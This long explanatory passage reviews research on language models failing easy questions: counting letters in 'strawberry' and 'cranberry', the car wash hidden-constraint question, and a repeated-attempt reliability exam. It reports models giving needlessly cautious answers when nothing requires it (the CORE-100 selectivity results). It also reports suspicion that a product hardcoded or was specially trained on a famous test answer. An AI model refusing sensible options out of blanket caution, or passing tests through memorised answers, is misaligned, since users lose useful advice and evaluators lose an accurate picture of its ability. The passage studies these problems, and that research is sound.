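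One objection is that these models learned from text in which whole words and large pieces of words are tokens, so giving them single letters afterward is not the same as training them on letters from the start. Xu and Ma partly answer this. They rewrote movie reviews and other short texts letter by letter, and the models could still tell positive from negative ones with only slightly lower accuracy, so they could evidently read text in this form. But this task is more forgiving than counting, because a model can recognize an angry review from a few legible words, while missing a single letter makes a count wrong.

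Rabe and colleagues come closer to a fair test, because they changed how the models learned. They trained pairs of small models from scratch on the same text in the same order, one with ordinary embeddings and the other with embeddings that also encoded the letters of each token. The largest pair, with just under a billion parameters, then answered questions about the spelling of common and less common words. The extra information raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 percent on counting letters and from 10.3 to 16.2 percent on naming the letter at a given position. Neither model could write a single word backwards. When asked about "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the modified one answered 3.

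Tokenization therefore seems to cause errors, since accuracy more than doubled when the letters were available. It can't be the only cause, because the modified model still got nearly three in four counting questions wrong. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in a frontier model.

### Teaching a model to count

Conde and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on words labeled with their number of r's, then tested it on the 7,790 words, which were not in the training set. Its errors fell from 1,188 to 57. A little extra training should not help much if the model lacked the ability to count letters. The researchers did the same with the letters a and m, and tested every version on all three letters.

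| Version of GPT-4o | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

The model trained to count r's also made far fewer errors counting m's. Learning how many r's each token contains would not help with m, so the model must have learned something about counting letters in general, or at least about when to apply an ability it already had. However, training on r or m left errors with the letter a almost unchanged, which Conde and colleagues do not explain.

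Xu and Ma got a less encouraging result from Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta. Training on their letter question raised its accuracy on that question from 34.6 to 70.4 percent. But its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8 to 35 percent, and at giving the length of a word from 74.6 to 64.4 percent. A developer can therefore improve a model's answers to one kind of question without making it good at spelling, so a later model's success with "strawberry" doesn't necessarily mean that it spells well.

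### Where the count gets lost

Later studies have looked for the right answer inside the model. They mainly use a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the answer from the vectors in one of the model's layers. If the probe works on words it was not trained on, the vectors contain some information about the answer, even if the model writes the wrong one.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, tested twelve openly available models with two to nine billion parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the correct answers were split equally among 1, 2 and 3. Most models did little better than guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models that had not been trained to follow instructions answered 1 nearly every time, while the Llama models without that training spread their answers about evenly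 over the three numbers. A model that always answers 1 would score much higher on ordinary words, where most letters occur once.

The probes did far better than the models. At the last token of the word, they gave the right count more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even for words the model got wrong. They were less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Datta and colleagues also calculated what the model would have answered if it had stopped after each layer. In the cases they examined, the last layers moved probability away from the right number and toward the model's habitual answer. They concluded that the models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

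*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a task in which the model counts repeated tokens. It attributes the errors to routing, the way information moves between parts of the model. Since this task does not require spelling, the result supports the view that models can have trouble with counting itself.

A probe in such studies can be right for the wrong reason. Words in which a letter occurs three times tend to be long, so a probe can do fairly well by detecting long words. Acharya and colleagues found this problem in their own data, where guessing from length alone gave the right count 43.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for always choosing the most common answer. The probe did better than the best guess from such shortcuts in only 2 of their 16 models.

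They then chose words and letters so that the answer could not be guessed from the word's length, the letter in question or the number of repeated letters. With these words and three worked examples in the prompt, the probe was more accurate than the shortcuts in 14 of the 16 models, so the models do contain information about letter counts. The probes were also about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, and the gap did not shrink in larger models.

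That supports a weaker version of what Datta and colleagues claim. Their probes may also have benefited from word length, so the 80 percent figure probably exaggerates how often the models had the right count. They tested the probes on words that weren't used in training, which prevents memorization but doesn't rule out the use of word length. Acharya and colleagues add that a probe is trained on hundreds of labeled examples while the model is given three, so unused ability doesn't explain all of the difference.

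Other evidence suggests that models do more than look up stored spellings. Acharya and colleagues found that asking about a property such as a word's last letter produces additional information in the later layers. Larger models produced more of it, but for counting there was no clear increase with model size. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) likewise reports that letters become much easier to read from a model's vectors at a certain point in its later layers.

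On balance, the later work suggests two causes for these errors. Some occur because tokenization forces the model to recall spellings, although much of the relevant information is usually present in the model. Many of the others occur when the model has to combine the letters into a number and use that number in its answer. This evidence comes from models with at most 14 billion parameters that had to answer immediately. Outside researchers cannot run the same probes on GPT-5.5 or Claude.

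### Why spelling the word out helps

A model usually gets the count right if it first writes the letters one by one. Each letter then becomes its own token in the context, so the model no longer has to extract it from the vector for "berry". If the model also writes a running total, as in "r (1)", it only has to check one letter and perhaps add one at each step. This spreads the work over dozens of passes through the model's layers instead of one.

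Spelled-out words are common enough in training text that recalling a word's spelling is much easier than recalling a letter count. When Xu and Ma had GPT-4o reason before answering, its accuracy approached 100 percent on the letter question and on their three other tasks. Every reasoning method they tried also helped the weaker models. The most dependable method was to have the model work through the question several times and take the most common answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and its internal name was apparently "Strawberry", according to Conde and colleagues.

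The method can still go wrong, especially in small models. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) includes a reasoning trace in which a model starts from the premise that "strawberry" has eight letters. It first spells the word s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r and counts nine. It then spells the word correctly but again counts nine, reaches ten on the next attempt, and raises the possibility that it has the wrong word. A spelling error at the start carries over into every later step, and the model may not be able to tell which of its attempts is correct.

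*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes another trace, in which a model counts the r's in the misspelled word "strawberrry". The model lists the letters correctly and finds four r's, but then expresses doubt, citing a count of two for "strawberry". Either that famous wrong answer or the tendency that produced it still interfered with a correct count.

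In 2024, GPT-4o could spell "strawberry" and count letters it had written out, so it could have counted the r's correctly by spelling the word first. It often answered immediately instead. Most people multiplying 47 by 86 use paper because they know they are likely to make a mistake in their heads. GPT-4o often failed to switch to a safer method when its immediate answers were unreliable, and in this sense the error was also a failure of self-knowledge. This sense of the term assumes nothing about whether a model can examine itself.

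Xu and Ma found the same thing in models specially trained for programming. When told to write Python code for the counting questions, these models produced programs that worked perfectly. When asked only the question, they answered in words and were often wrong. Rewording the question did not help, so the models are unlikely to have misunderstood it. A more likely explanation is that short questions usually have short answers in training text, and nothing about "how many r's" marks it as a question that needs working out.

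A reasoning mode solves much of this problem by making the model write out steps even when it would otherwise answer directly. The error can return if the user or the software turns the mode off for questions that look easy, as a question about one short word does.

### After the question became famous

By late 2025 the leading models generally answered the original question correctly, so Rabe and colleagues tried variations on November 16, 2025. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini all made mistakes. Gemini failed when the researchers added an extra r to "strawberry" and a confusing remark in parentheses. Made-up words and other misspellings also caused errors. The researchers say the examples were not hard to find, but they published only a selection of failures, which can't be used to calculate an error rate.

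Misspelled words may be harder because the tokenizer splits them into unusual pieces. *SubTokenTest* (2026) probed Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the amount of letter information in its vectors depends strongly on the form of the text. The researchers think this partly explains why models have more trouble with text that contains errors or has no meaning. A model that has learned to spell "berry" may get little help from that when the word ends in "berrry".

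Given these failures, models could have come to get "strawberry" right in several ways. Thousands of articles, posts and papers now give the answer, and any of them may end up in training data, so that a model can answer the question from memory. Researchers call this contamination. A developer may also deliberately add the question to the later stages of training, and the experiments by Conde and colleagues show how effective a narrow set of examples can be. Rabe and colleagues published screenshots from January 7, 2026, as evidence that recent models had received explicit training on the question. A company can also write an instruction or a fixed answer into the product around the model.

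ChatGPT was apparently slow to improve. Around the time of GPT-5.2, the news site Dataconomy got the right answer from Claude, Gemini, Grok, Qwen and Copilot, while Çıtak, writing for TechBriefly, still described miscounting the r's in "strawberry" as a flaw of OpenAI's model. Dataconomy attributed the difference to the other systems' tokenizers, which is doubtful for Copilot because it uses OpenAI's models. Both reports are short and give no details about settings or repeated trials.

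On April 28, 2026, the official ChatGPT account on X posted "at long last" with a picture of ChatGPT correctly counting the r's in "strawberry". Users soon replied with "cranberry", which also has three r's, one near the beginning and two in "berry". ChatGPT told one user that the word has one r. According to 9to5Google, it gave this answer repeatedly, and people suspected that OpenAI had hardcoded the answer for "strawberry". TechRadar's *ChatGPT anunció que por fin puede superar la sencilla prueba* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 correctly found three r's in "strawberry" but only two in "cranberry". The ChatGPT account's post also claimed success on the car wash question, which the next section covers.

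A general improvement in counting should have helped with both words, since they are so similar. The replies are therefore good evidence that success with "strawberry" did not carry over reliably to the other word. They are weaker evidence of a hardcoded answer, because contaminated training data would produce the same pattern, and luck could too with only a few attempts at each word. An outsider would at least have to ask about both words many times under the same settings to distinguish these explanations.

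The same month, Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. He reviewed GPT-5.5 after getting early access to it, and in One Useful Thing's *Sign of the future* he listed counting letters among the things that are "now trivial for AI to do". He made the remark in passing in an article about much harder tasks and gave no test results for it.

Both observations could be accurate. Mollick mostly worked with GPT-5.5 Pro and with Codex, a programming product in which the model can run code, while the people who asked about "cranberry" used the ordinary chat window. In 2024, reasoning had already raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 82 to nearly 100 percent. Neither Mollick nor TechRadar says how much reasoning the model did before it counted, so a difference in reasoning is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation. In any case, "trivial" is too strong for the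 product most people were using that April.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic letter-counting test of the frontier models released in autumn 2026, with or without reasoning. Judging by older results, they probably make few mistakes on ordinary English words when they reason or run code. Their accuracy when they answer immediately is much less certain. A November 2026 study by Acharya and colleagues covers only small models, most of them from earlier years.

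### What a famous question can no longer show

The correct answer to the strawberry question, three, used to be modest evidence that a model could count letters. It is now very weak evidence, because a model can give it after counting, recalling one of the many texts that contain it, or being trained specifically on that question.

A wrong answer still means that something failed, but the cause is no longer clear. The model may be repeating the many online quotations of chatbots saying "two", so a wrong answer doesn't show that it can't spell. It was also a mistake in 2024 to conclude that a model that failed on "strawberry" could do nothing useful.

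Replacing "strawberry" with "cranberry" helps only for a while. The cranberry question has also been famous since April 2026, and a developer can quickly add a list of berries to the training data. A more durable test would draw words at random for every run, including invented ones. It would use equal numbers of words with one, two and three occurrences of the letter, so that a model could not do well by always answering 1. It would also ask each question several times and report whether the model reasoned or ran code.

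"Strawberry" could still be useful as one half of such a test. If a model always counts its r's correctly but often miscounts those in unfamiliar words with the same number, the difference is a rough measure of how much the model's success on "strawberry" depends on the question being famous. The next section describes paired questions that apply the same idea to common sense. Newly written questions, discussed later, avoid the problem until they too become well known.

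## Walking or driving to the car wash

On February 15, 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

The question contains a hidden constraint, an unstated fact that decides the right answer. The user gives the distance, and 50 meters is a good reason to walk for most errands, but he doesn't mention that the car has to come along. The model has to infer this from the purpose of the trip. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, connects the mistake to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A machine has no general method for telling which of the many unstated facts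 about a situation matter. Tokenization, which partly explains models' trouble with "strawberry", doesn't explain this mistake because the question requires no spelling.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Within days, Opper, a company that sells access to many developers' models, asked 53 models the question. Each had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 11 models were right when asked once. Opper then asked each model ten times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right some of the time, and 33 were never right.

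More capable models did not reliably do better. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old, lightweight model, outperformed GPT-5, which answered correctly seven times out of ten. The newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never answered correctly. Opper used each company's default settings, so some of these differences may come from how much reasoning the models did. But the models had not learned the answer from the viral post, because it was only a few days old.

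Some of the explanations were strange. Perplexity's Sonar correctly answered "drive" the first time, but its reason was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 meters. In the repeated test, it made the same argument but concluded all ten times that the user should walk. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it.

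Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects answers from large numbers of people, ask 10,000 people to choose between the same two options, and only 71.5 percent chose to drive. Wunderlich's claim that any human gets the question right by instinct is therefore wrong, at least for people who answer quickly. Some participants probably pressed a button without reading, but random pressing is right half the time, so it could explain all the errors only if 57 percent of the participants had done it. More likely, a good many people read the question and made the same mistake as the models.

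The human figure is less useful for judging how reliable a model is. Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, at 70 percent, did about as well as the average person, at 71.5 percent. But the 10,000 people each answered once and disagreed with one another, while GPT-5 contradicted itself. The models also had to give reasons, and a person asked to do the same might have noticed the mistake.

### How distance affects the answer

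The most thorough study of such questions is *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). One part of it examines how the answer changes with the distance. The researchers took seven openly available models and calculated how strongly each favored one answer over the other:

score = log P("walk") − log P("drive")

A score of zero means that the model gives both answers the same probability. A score of 2.2 means that it gives "walk" about nine times the probability of "drive", and a negative score means that "drive" is more likely.

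Li and colleagues varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both in the car wash question and in a question about getting coffee, where distance should matter. A model that understood the car wash question would prefer driving at every distance, so its score would stay below zero and hardly change. Six of the seven models preferred walking at short distances. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving even at 10 meters, but its score still fell as the distance grew. In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance much as the coffee score did, with correlations between the two curves of 0.80 to 0.97.

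The purpose of the trip lowered the score by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points, depending on the model. For most models, this was not enough to make driving the preferred answer at short distances.

| Model | Score for coffee shop at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it preferred driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
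| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to get the original question right, largely because it had little preference for walking even without the car wash. The car wash lowered its score by 3.0 points at 10 meters. The same reduction would have left GPT-OSS-20B at +1.6, still in favor of walking. The models seem to have weighed the need for the car against the short distance, when that need alone should have decided the answer.

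Li and colleagues found the same pattern when the user wanted to fill up the car or replace a flat tire. The constraint had more effect when the user had to get a large purchase home, and four of six models chose correctly at every distance in that case.

The reduction was only roughly constant. For GPT-OSS-20B it was 1.9 points at 10 meters and 2.0 on average, but for Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 meters and 4.9 on average. The scores are also for immediate answers, since the researchers did not let the models write anything first. The format clearly matters, because GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all six wordings of the question in this study but chose it only once in ten attempts in Opper's test.

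An earlier version of the study reported that the distance influences the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the user's goal, and this range has spread more widely than these curves. The researchers calculated the ratio by replacing each part of the question in turn and measuring how far the score moved. The reported range matches the results they got by changing the distance to 100 kilometers and the goal to buying a coffee. A change from 100 meters to 100 kilometers is extreme, so a large effect is unsurprising. When they used the vaguer phrases "not far from my home" and "take care of something", the ratio for the same six models was between 1.2 and 18.7. For GPT-OSS-120B, which they added later, it was 0.5, so the goal mattered more than the distance. Li and colleagues now treat the ratio as only a rough ranking.

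### When a right answer comes from caution

To find out whether the problem goes beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 prompts, and tested 14 models on it. The benchmark has five kinds of hidden constraint: something must be present, like the car; the chosen method cannot do the job, like a person carrying a sofa; a precondition is not met; a business does not offer the service; or the time is wrong. When a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2 percent of the time on average, but only 61.5 percent when something had to be present.

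The earlier version also reported that no model scored above 75 percent. The scoring required ten right answers out of ten and included prompts without any hidden constraint. The current version warns against using that figure to measure how well models handle hidden constraints.

Right answers are also hard to interpret. A model may say "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend the more cautious option whatever the question. A test can't distinguish between these explanations if it contains only questions like this one, where the cautious option is right.

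Li and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. The questions in each pair differ in one fact, which reverses the right answer. In one pair, somebody has to get either a couch or a lamp home from a place near their apartment. The couch is far too heavy to carry, so the short distance is misleading, but carrying the lamp is sensible. A model that understands the constraint should change its answer between the two versions, while one that is merely cautious will advise against carrying either item.

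The researchers measure this with selectivity:

selectivity = rate of cautious answers when the constraint applies − rate of cautious answers when it does not

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1. A model that always chooses the cautious option gets every couch question right but has a selectivity of 0. A model that always recommends carrying also has a selectivity of 0. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time it was necessary and 18 percent of the time when it was not, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

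| | Cautious answers when the constraint applies | Cautious answers when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have looked flawless in a test that included only the first version of each question. But in 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually gave the cautious answer to both versions, so its right answers in those pairs are no evidence that it had noticed the constraint. GPT-5.4 usually gave the cautious answer to both versions in 29 pairs. In another 8, GPT-5.4 usually took the shortcut both times, so it missed the constraint when it mattered.

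Selectivity counts both errors equally, though one is often more serious than the other. Hiring a van for a lamp wastes some money, but someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed. Someone who mainly wants to avoid impossible advice might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to a more selective model that occasionally misses a constraint.

The human score is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from trained annotators whose answers decided which questions stayed in the benchmark. A question stayed only if at least four in five raters agreed on the answer to each version. The original benchmark's car wash scenario, the most famous question of this kind, failed this screening even after a rewrite. Li and colleagues don't say whether the raters disagreed about the car wash itself or about the version without the constraint.

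Constraints about presence remained the hardest in CORE-100. Across the ten models, 73 percent of answers to these questions were right, compared with at least 92 percent for every other kind of hidden constraint. On the 16 presence questions, GPT-5.4 was right in 47 percent of its attempts, Llama 4 Scout in 28 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the other kinds. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, and the models correctly answered "drive" 46 percent of the time on average.

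Graders can also make mistakes on paired questions. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to grade some of the answers, and for half of the trial they gave it the hidden constraint. GPT-5.4 then applied the constraint even to versions of the questions where it no longer held, and marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those versions as wrong. It made no such errors when given only the question, the right answer and the response.

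### What a different prompt can do

Changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, can take the same model from always wrong to always right on the car wash question. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six system prompts, with the distance set at 100 meters.

| System prompt | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
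| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and four reasoning steps | 17 |
| Role, four steps and facts | 19 |
| Role, four steps, facts and further background | 20 |

The four steps (situation, task, action, result) come from a standard method for answering job interview questions. They made the model write down what the user wanted to achieve before it recommended anything. In all 17 right answers in the fourth row, the model described the task as one involving the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three wrong answers, it described the task as getting the person there. Once the model has written about moving the car, it is much more likely to write "drive".

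The facts alone helped far less, even though one of them was that the car was parked in the driveway. This suggests that the model erred mainly by failing to use information rather than by lacking it. The last three rows differ by at most three answers, so they are weak evidence that the added facts and background helped.

Two weeks later, the same researcher found that the four steps do not work in every setting (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*). With the short prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100. With the same four steps inside the 60-line system prompt of an interview-coaching product, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

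Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In a separate trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", then worked through the steps, noted that the car had to be at the car wash and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation plausibly accounts for that reply but fits the main experiment less well. Under the profile that produced no right answers, none of the 20 responses mentioned that the car had to be there, so the reasoning did not simply come too late. The study also has no result for Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so we can't be confident that they led to the perfect score.

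In both of these studies the right answer is always "drive", so a prompt that only made the model more cautious would seem to fix the error. Li and colleagues checked for this on the pairs in CORE-100 with three general instructions, which told four models to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction brought a statistically reliable improvement, a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was told to break the goal into steps.

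Instructing GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions raised its rate of right answers by only 0.004 when the constraint applied, and its rate of needless caution by 0.049, though this method should have suited the car wash problem especially well. All the constraints GPT-5.4 missed concerned presence, so even if the whole gain came from the 16 questions about presence, its success rate on them would have risen only from 47 to about 50 percent. A further instruction, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, as the model began to answer as if the constraint always applied.

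The same instruction, to list the conditions, looks more helpful on the earlier benchmark, but the total scores can mislead. Llama 4 Scout's total rose from 51.2 to 57.8 percent because it did better on questions where the hidden constraint had been removed. On questions that kept the constraint, its score fell from 66.9 to 57.0 percent. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds. It is unclear why the two benchmarks disagree, since they differ in their questions, answer format and scoring. Jo's experiments show that a prompt can get one model to answer one question correctly, but there is little evidence so far that any prompt solves the problem of hidden constraints in general.

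### Whether the model knows that the car must be there

Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably knew how car washes work even when it recommended walking. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 95 percent of the time without a system prompt. The follow-up question gives the answer away, but a model without the relevant knowledge could not have used the hint.

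Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for this knowledge inside two openly available models. They used probes, the simple classifiers also used to look for letter counts. The probes used a model's internal vectors to classify whether a question had an active hidden constraint, and were right 94.5 percent of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88 percent for GPT-OSS-20B. As with letter counts, the probes may have used a shortcut, because the researchers started from the earlier benchmark, where removing a constraint often changed much of the wording.

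They then tested whether the models could use the information. They ran a version of each question that stated the constraint openly, copied the vector from the end of that prompt, and inserted it while the model processed the original question. In Qwen3-14B this moved the score toward the right answer by 6.4 points, which multiplies the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B it had almost no effect, perhaps because the vector lacked the information the model needed or because the model didn't use it. The title's claim that models know the constraint but don't use it is therefore better supported for some models than for others.

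Li, Krishnan and Padman also report that reasoning mode made four models much more cautious. In that mode, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 gave wrong answers to most of the questions that had no constraint, compared with only 18 percent of such questions in CORE-100 at its default setting. Reasoning may have this effect, but the gap is large enough to warrant checking the grading, because a grader given the constraint can easily mark correct answers as wrong.

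*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a broader explanation called salience bias, in which conspicuous details such as numbers distract models from what a task requires. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible, like carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car with gasoline. Each request includes about six irrelevant numbers on average. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not provide the plan or calculation.

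Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, passing 54.8 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5 percent of the time, and eight models passed less than 30 percent of the time. Models failed more often on requests with more numbers in all four categories of trap. This supports the idea of salience bias, but these were different requests, and those with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

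The low scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had made strong models fail, and when a model handled a request correctly, they rewrote it to hide the problem better. The scoring is also strict. In 21.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.5 noticed the problem early but did the calculation anyway. This serves users badly if they miss the warning, but it is a different mistake from recommending a walk to the car wash.

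Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge and that the wording of the request suppresses it. They retested four models on requests the models had failed, this time without the surrounding details, and the models recognized the impossibility more than 90 percent of the time. But they retested only failures in which the model had noticed the problem the first time, so it's no surprise that the models could state it again. The result is much weaker evidence about failures in which the model never mentioned the problem, which are the ones that resemble the car wash.

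### Whether the newest models still fail

Some models could solve the original problem before it became famous, and others still could not by the summer of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly in all ten of Opper's trials in February and on every presence question in CORE-100 in July. GPT-5.4 got those presence questions wrong in more than half of its attempts, although OpenAI had claimed in April that ChatGPT could now handle the car wash problem. The claim and the test result may both be accurate, because a product can behave differently from a model tested through an API, and Li and colleagues used default reasoning settings.

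Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of the models released in autumn 2026. As with "strawberry", a right answer to the famous question would be weak evidence. Asking the same question about a tire shop across the street is a somewhat better test.

Needless caution is the more common error in the strongest models tested. All ten models in CORE-100 chose the cautious option in at least about 12 percent of the cases where nothing required it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was close to the human rate of 10 percent, but GPT-5.4's was three times as high. The car wash question can't reveal this error, because a model that always says "drive" answers it correctly.

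## Easy questions asked again and again

The strawberry and car wash questions became famous through screenshots of single answers, which don't show whether the model would make the same mistake on a second attempt or on a similar question. When Opper asked 53 models the car wash question repeatedly, 15 were right on some attempts and wrong on others. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, applies this kind of repeated testing to 544 easy questions.

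### How Google DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started with failures that people had shared widely on X and Reddit after the release of new models. They added items from public lists of failures and elementary reasoning exams to make a pilot set of 500 questions. Many of these required several skills at once, so the researchers couldn't tell from a wrong answer which skill had failed. They therefore sorted the pilot questions into 23 narrow abilities, such as counting objects, identifying colors and obeying a strict formatting rule. For each ability they wrote new questions, called seeds, that could not have been in any model's training data.

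Three of the criteria for a seed describe what makes a failure spread online. The question and the mistake had to be easy to explain, people had to be able to answer the question with common sense or just by looking, and a wrong answer from a frontier model had to look absurd. Five models also attempted each candidate question four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong. The researchers found 321 questions that met all the criteria.

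The finished exam has 136 families of questions, each with a seed and three variants, and covers 20 of the 23 abilities. The variants change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed correctly.

One published question, about a picture of coffee mugs, is "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is four. A model has to find the mugs, ignore those in the background and check the others for steam. In the neon sign question, also published, a model has to find the third letter of each word and then name that letter's color. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions come with pictures and the other 228 are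 text only. Google has published 112 questions and keeps the other 432 private so that developers can't train their models on them.

### Right once and right every time

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt. Two other scores describe what happens over k attempts:

pass@k = share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts

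pass^k = share of questions the model answers correctly in all k attempts

Additional attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k. If a model has a 97 percent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, and its errors are independent, its chance of being right on all four of four attempts (pass^4) is 0.97^4, or about 89 percent. Its chance of being right at least once (pass@4) is 1 − 0.03^4, or over 99.99 percent.

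Kelly and colleagues extend both scores to families. Family pass^4, the strictest score, gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. Family pass@4 is more lenient, and Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

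These scores are useful because models with the same score of 97 percent on one attempt can have quite different patterns of error. The table shows what three invented models would score. The last column assumes that each family contains at most one question the model has trouble with.

| Where the model makes its errors | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
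| On every question, 3% of the time | 97% | over 99.99% | 89% | 61% |
| On 6% of questions, half the time | 97% | 99.6% | 94% | 78% |
| On 3% of questions, every time | 97% | 97% | 97% | 88% |

A model that always fails the same few questions does better on the strict scores than one that occasionally fails any of them.

Google sampled six answers to each question rather than four. The usual way to calculate the scores from a larger sample is to average over every possible choice of four answers. The software library scorio follows this approach, defining pass@k as the probability that at least one of k randomly selected answers is correct. There are 15 ways to choose four answers out of six. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 choices leave it out, so by this method pass^4 for that question falls to 33 percent, while pass@4 remains 100 percent.

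### What eighteen models scored

GPT-6.2 Astra had the best results of the 18 models. Faisal reports that it answered 97.8 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. GPT-6.2 Sol was next with 97.3 percent, then Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 96.8 percent. On family pass^4, Astra scored 92.4 percent and the five best models averaged 85.8 percent. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7 percent, and the weakest model scored 18.6 percent.

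The low scores make the models seem less accurate than they are. A model that was right nine times in ten on every question, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right in only 18.5 percent of families. The weakest model was probably right somewhat less often than nine times in ten, since errors tend to cluster on certain questions, but it would still have answered most questions correctly.

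With only 136 families, a score of 92.4 percent has a margin of error of roughly four or five percentage points, so small differences between the leading models mean little.

Kelly and colleagues asked whether models fail easy questions because they lack an ability or because they use it inconsistently. All five leading models scored 100 percent on family pass@4, and the weakest model scored close to 99 percent. These scores suggest inconsistent use, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the models did in the families they failed.

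Astra was wrong on 2.2 percent of its attempts. If those errors had been spread evenly across all the questions, it would have got a perfect result in roughly 70 percent of families. It got one in 92.4 percent, all but about ten families, so its errors must be concentrated in those ten. It may be unreliable in those families, answering each question wrongly about three times in ten. But its scores would be nearly the same if it always got a dozen particular questions wrong.

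With an error rate of 2.2 percent, Astra can be completely unable to solve at most about 12 of the 544 questions. A perfect family pass@4 would rule out even those 12, but only if the score requires at least one right answer to each of the four variants. If one right answer anywhere in a family is enough, a model could score 100 percent and still never solve a particular variant. Its success on the other variants would then show that it has the skill in some form but can't apply it to one picture or one wording. For the leading models, missing abilities therefore affect at most a small share of the exam's questions, though they may explain a good part of the few errors that remain.

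### Mistakes in seeing

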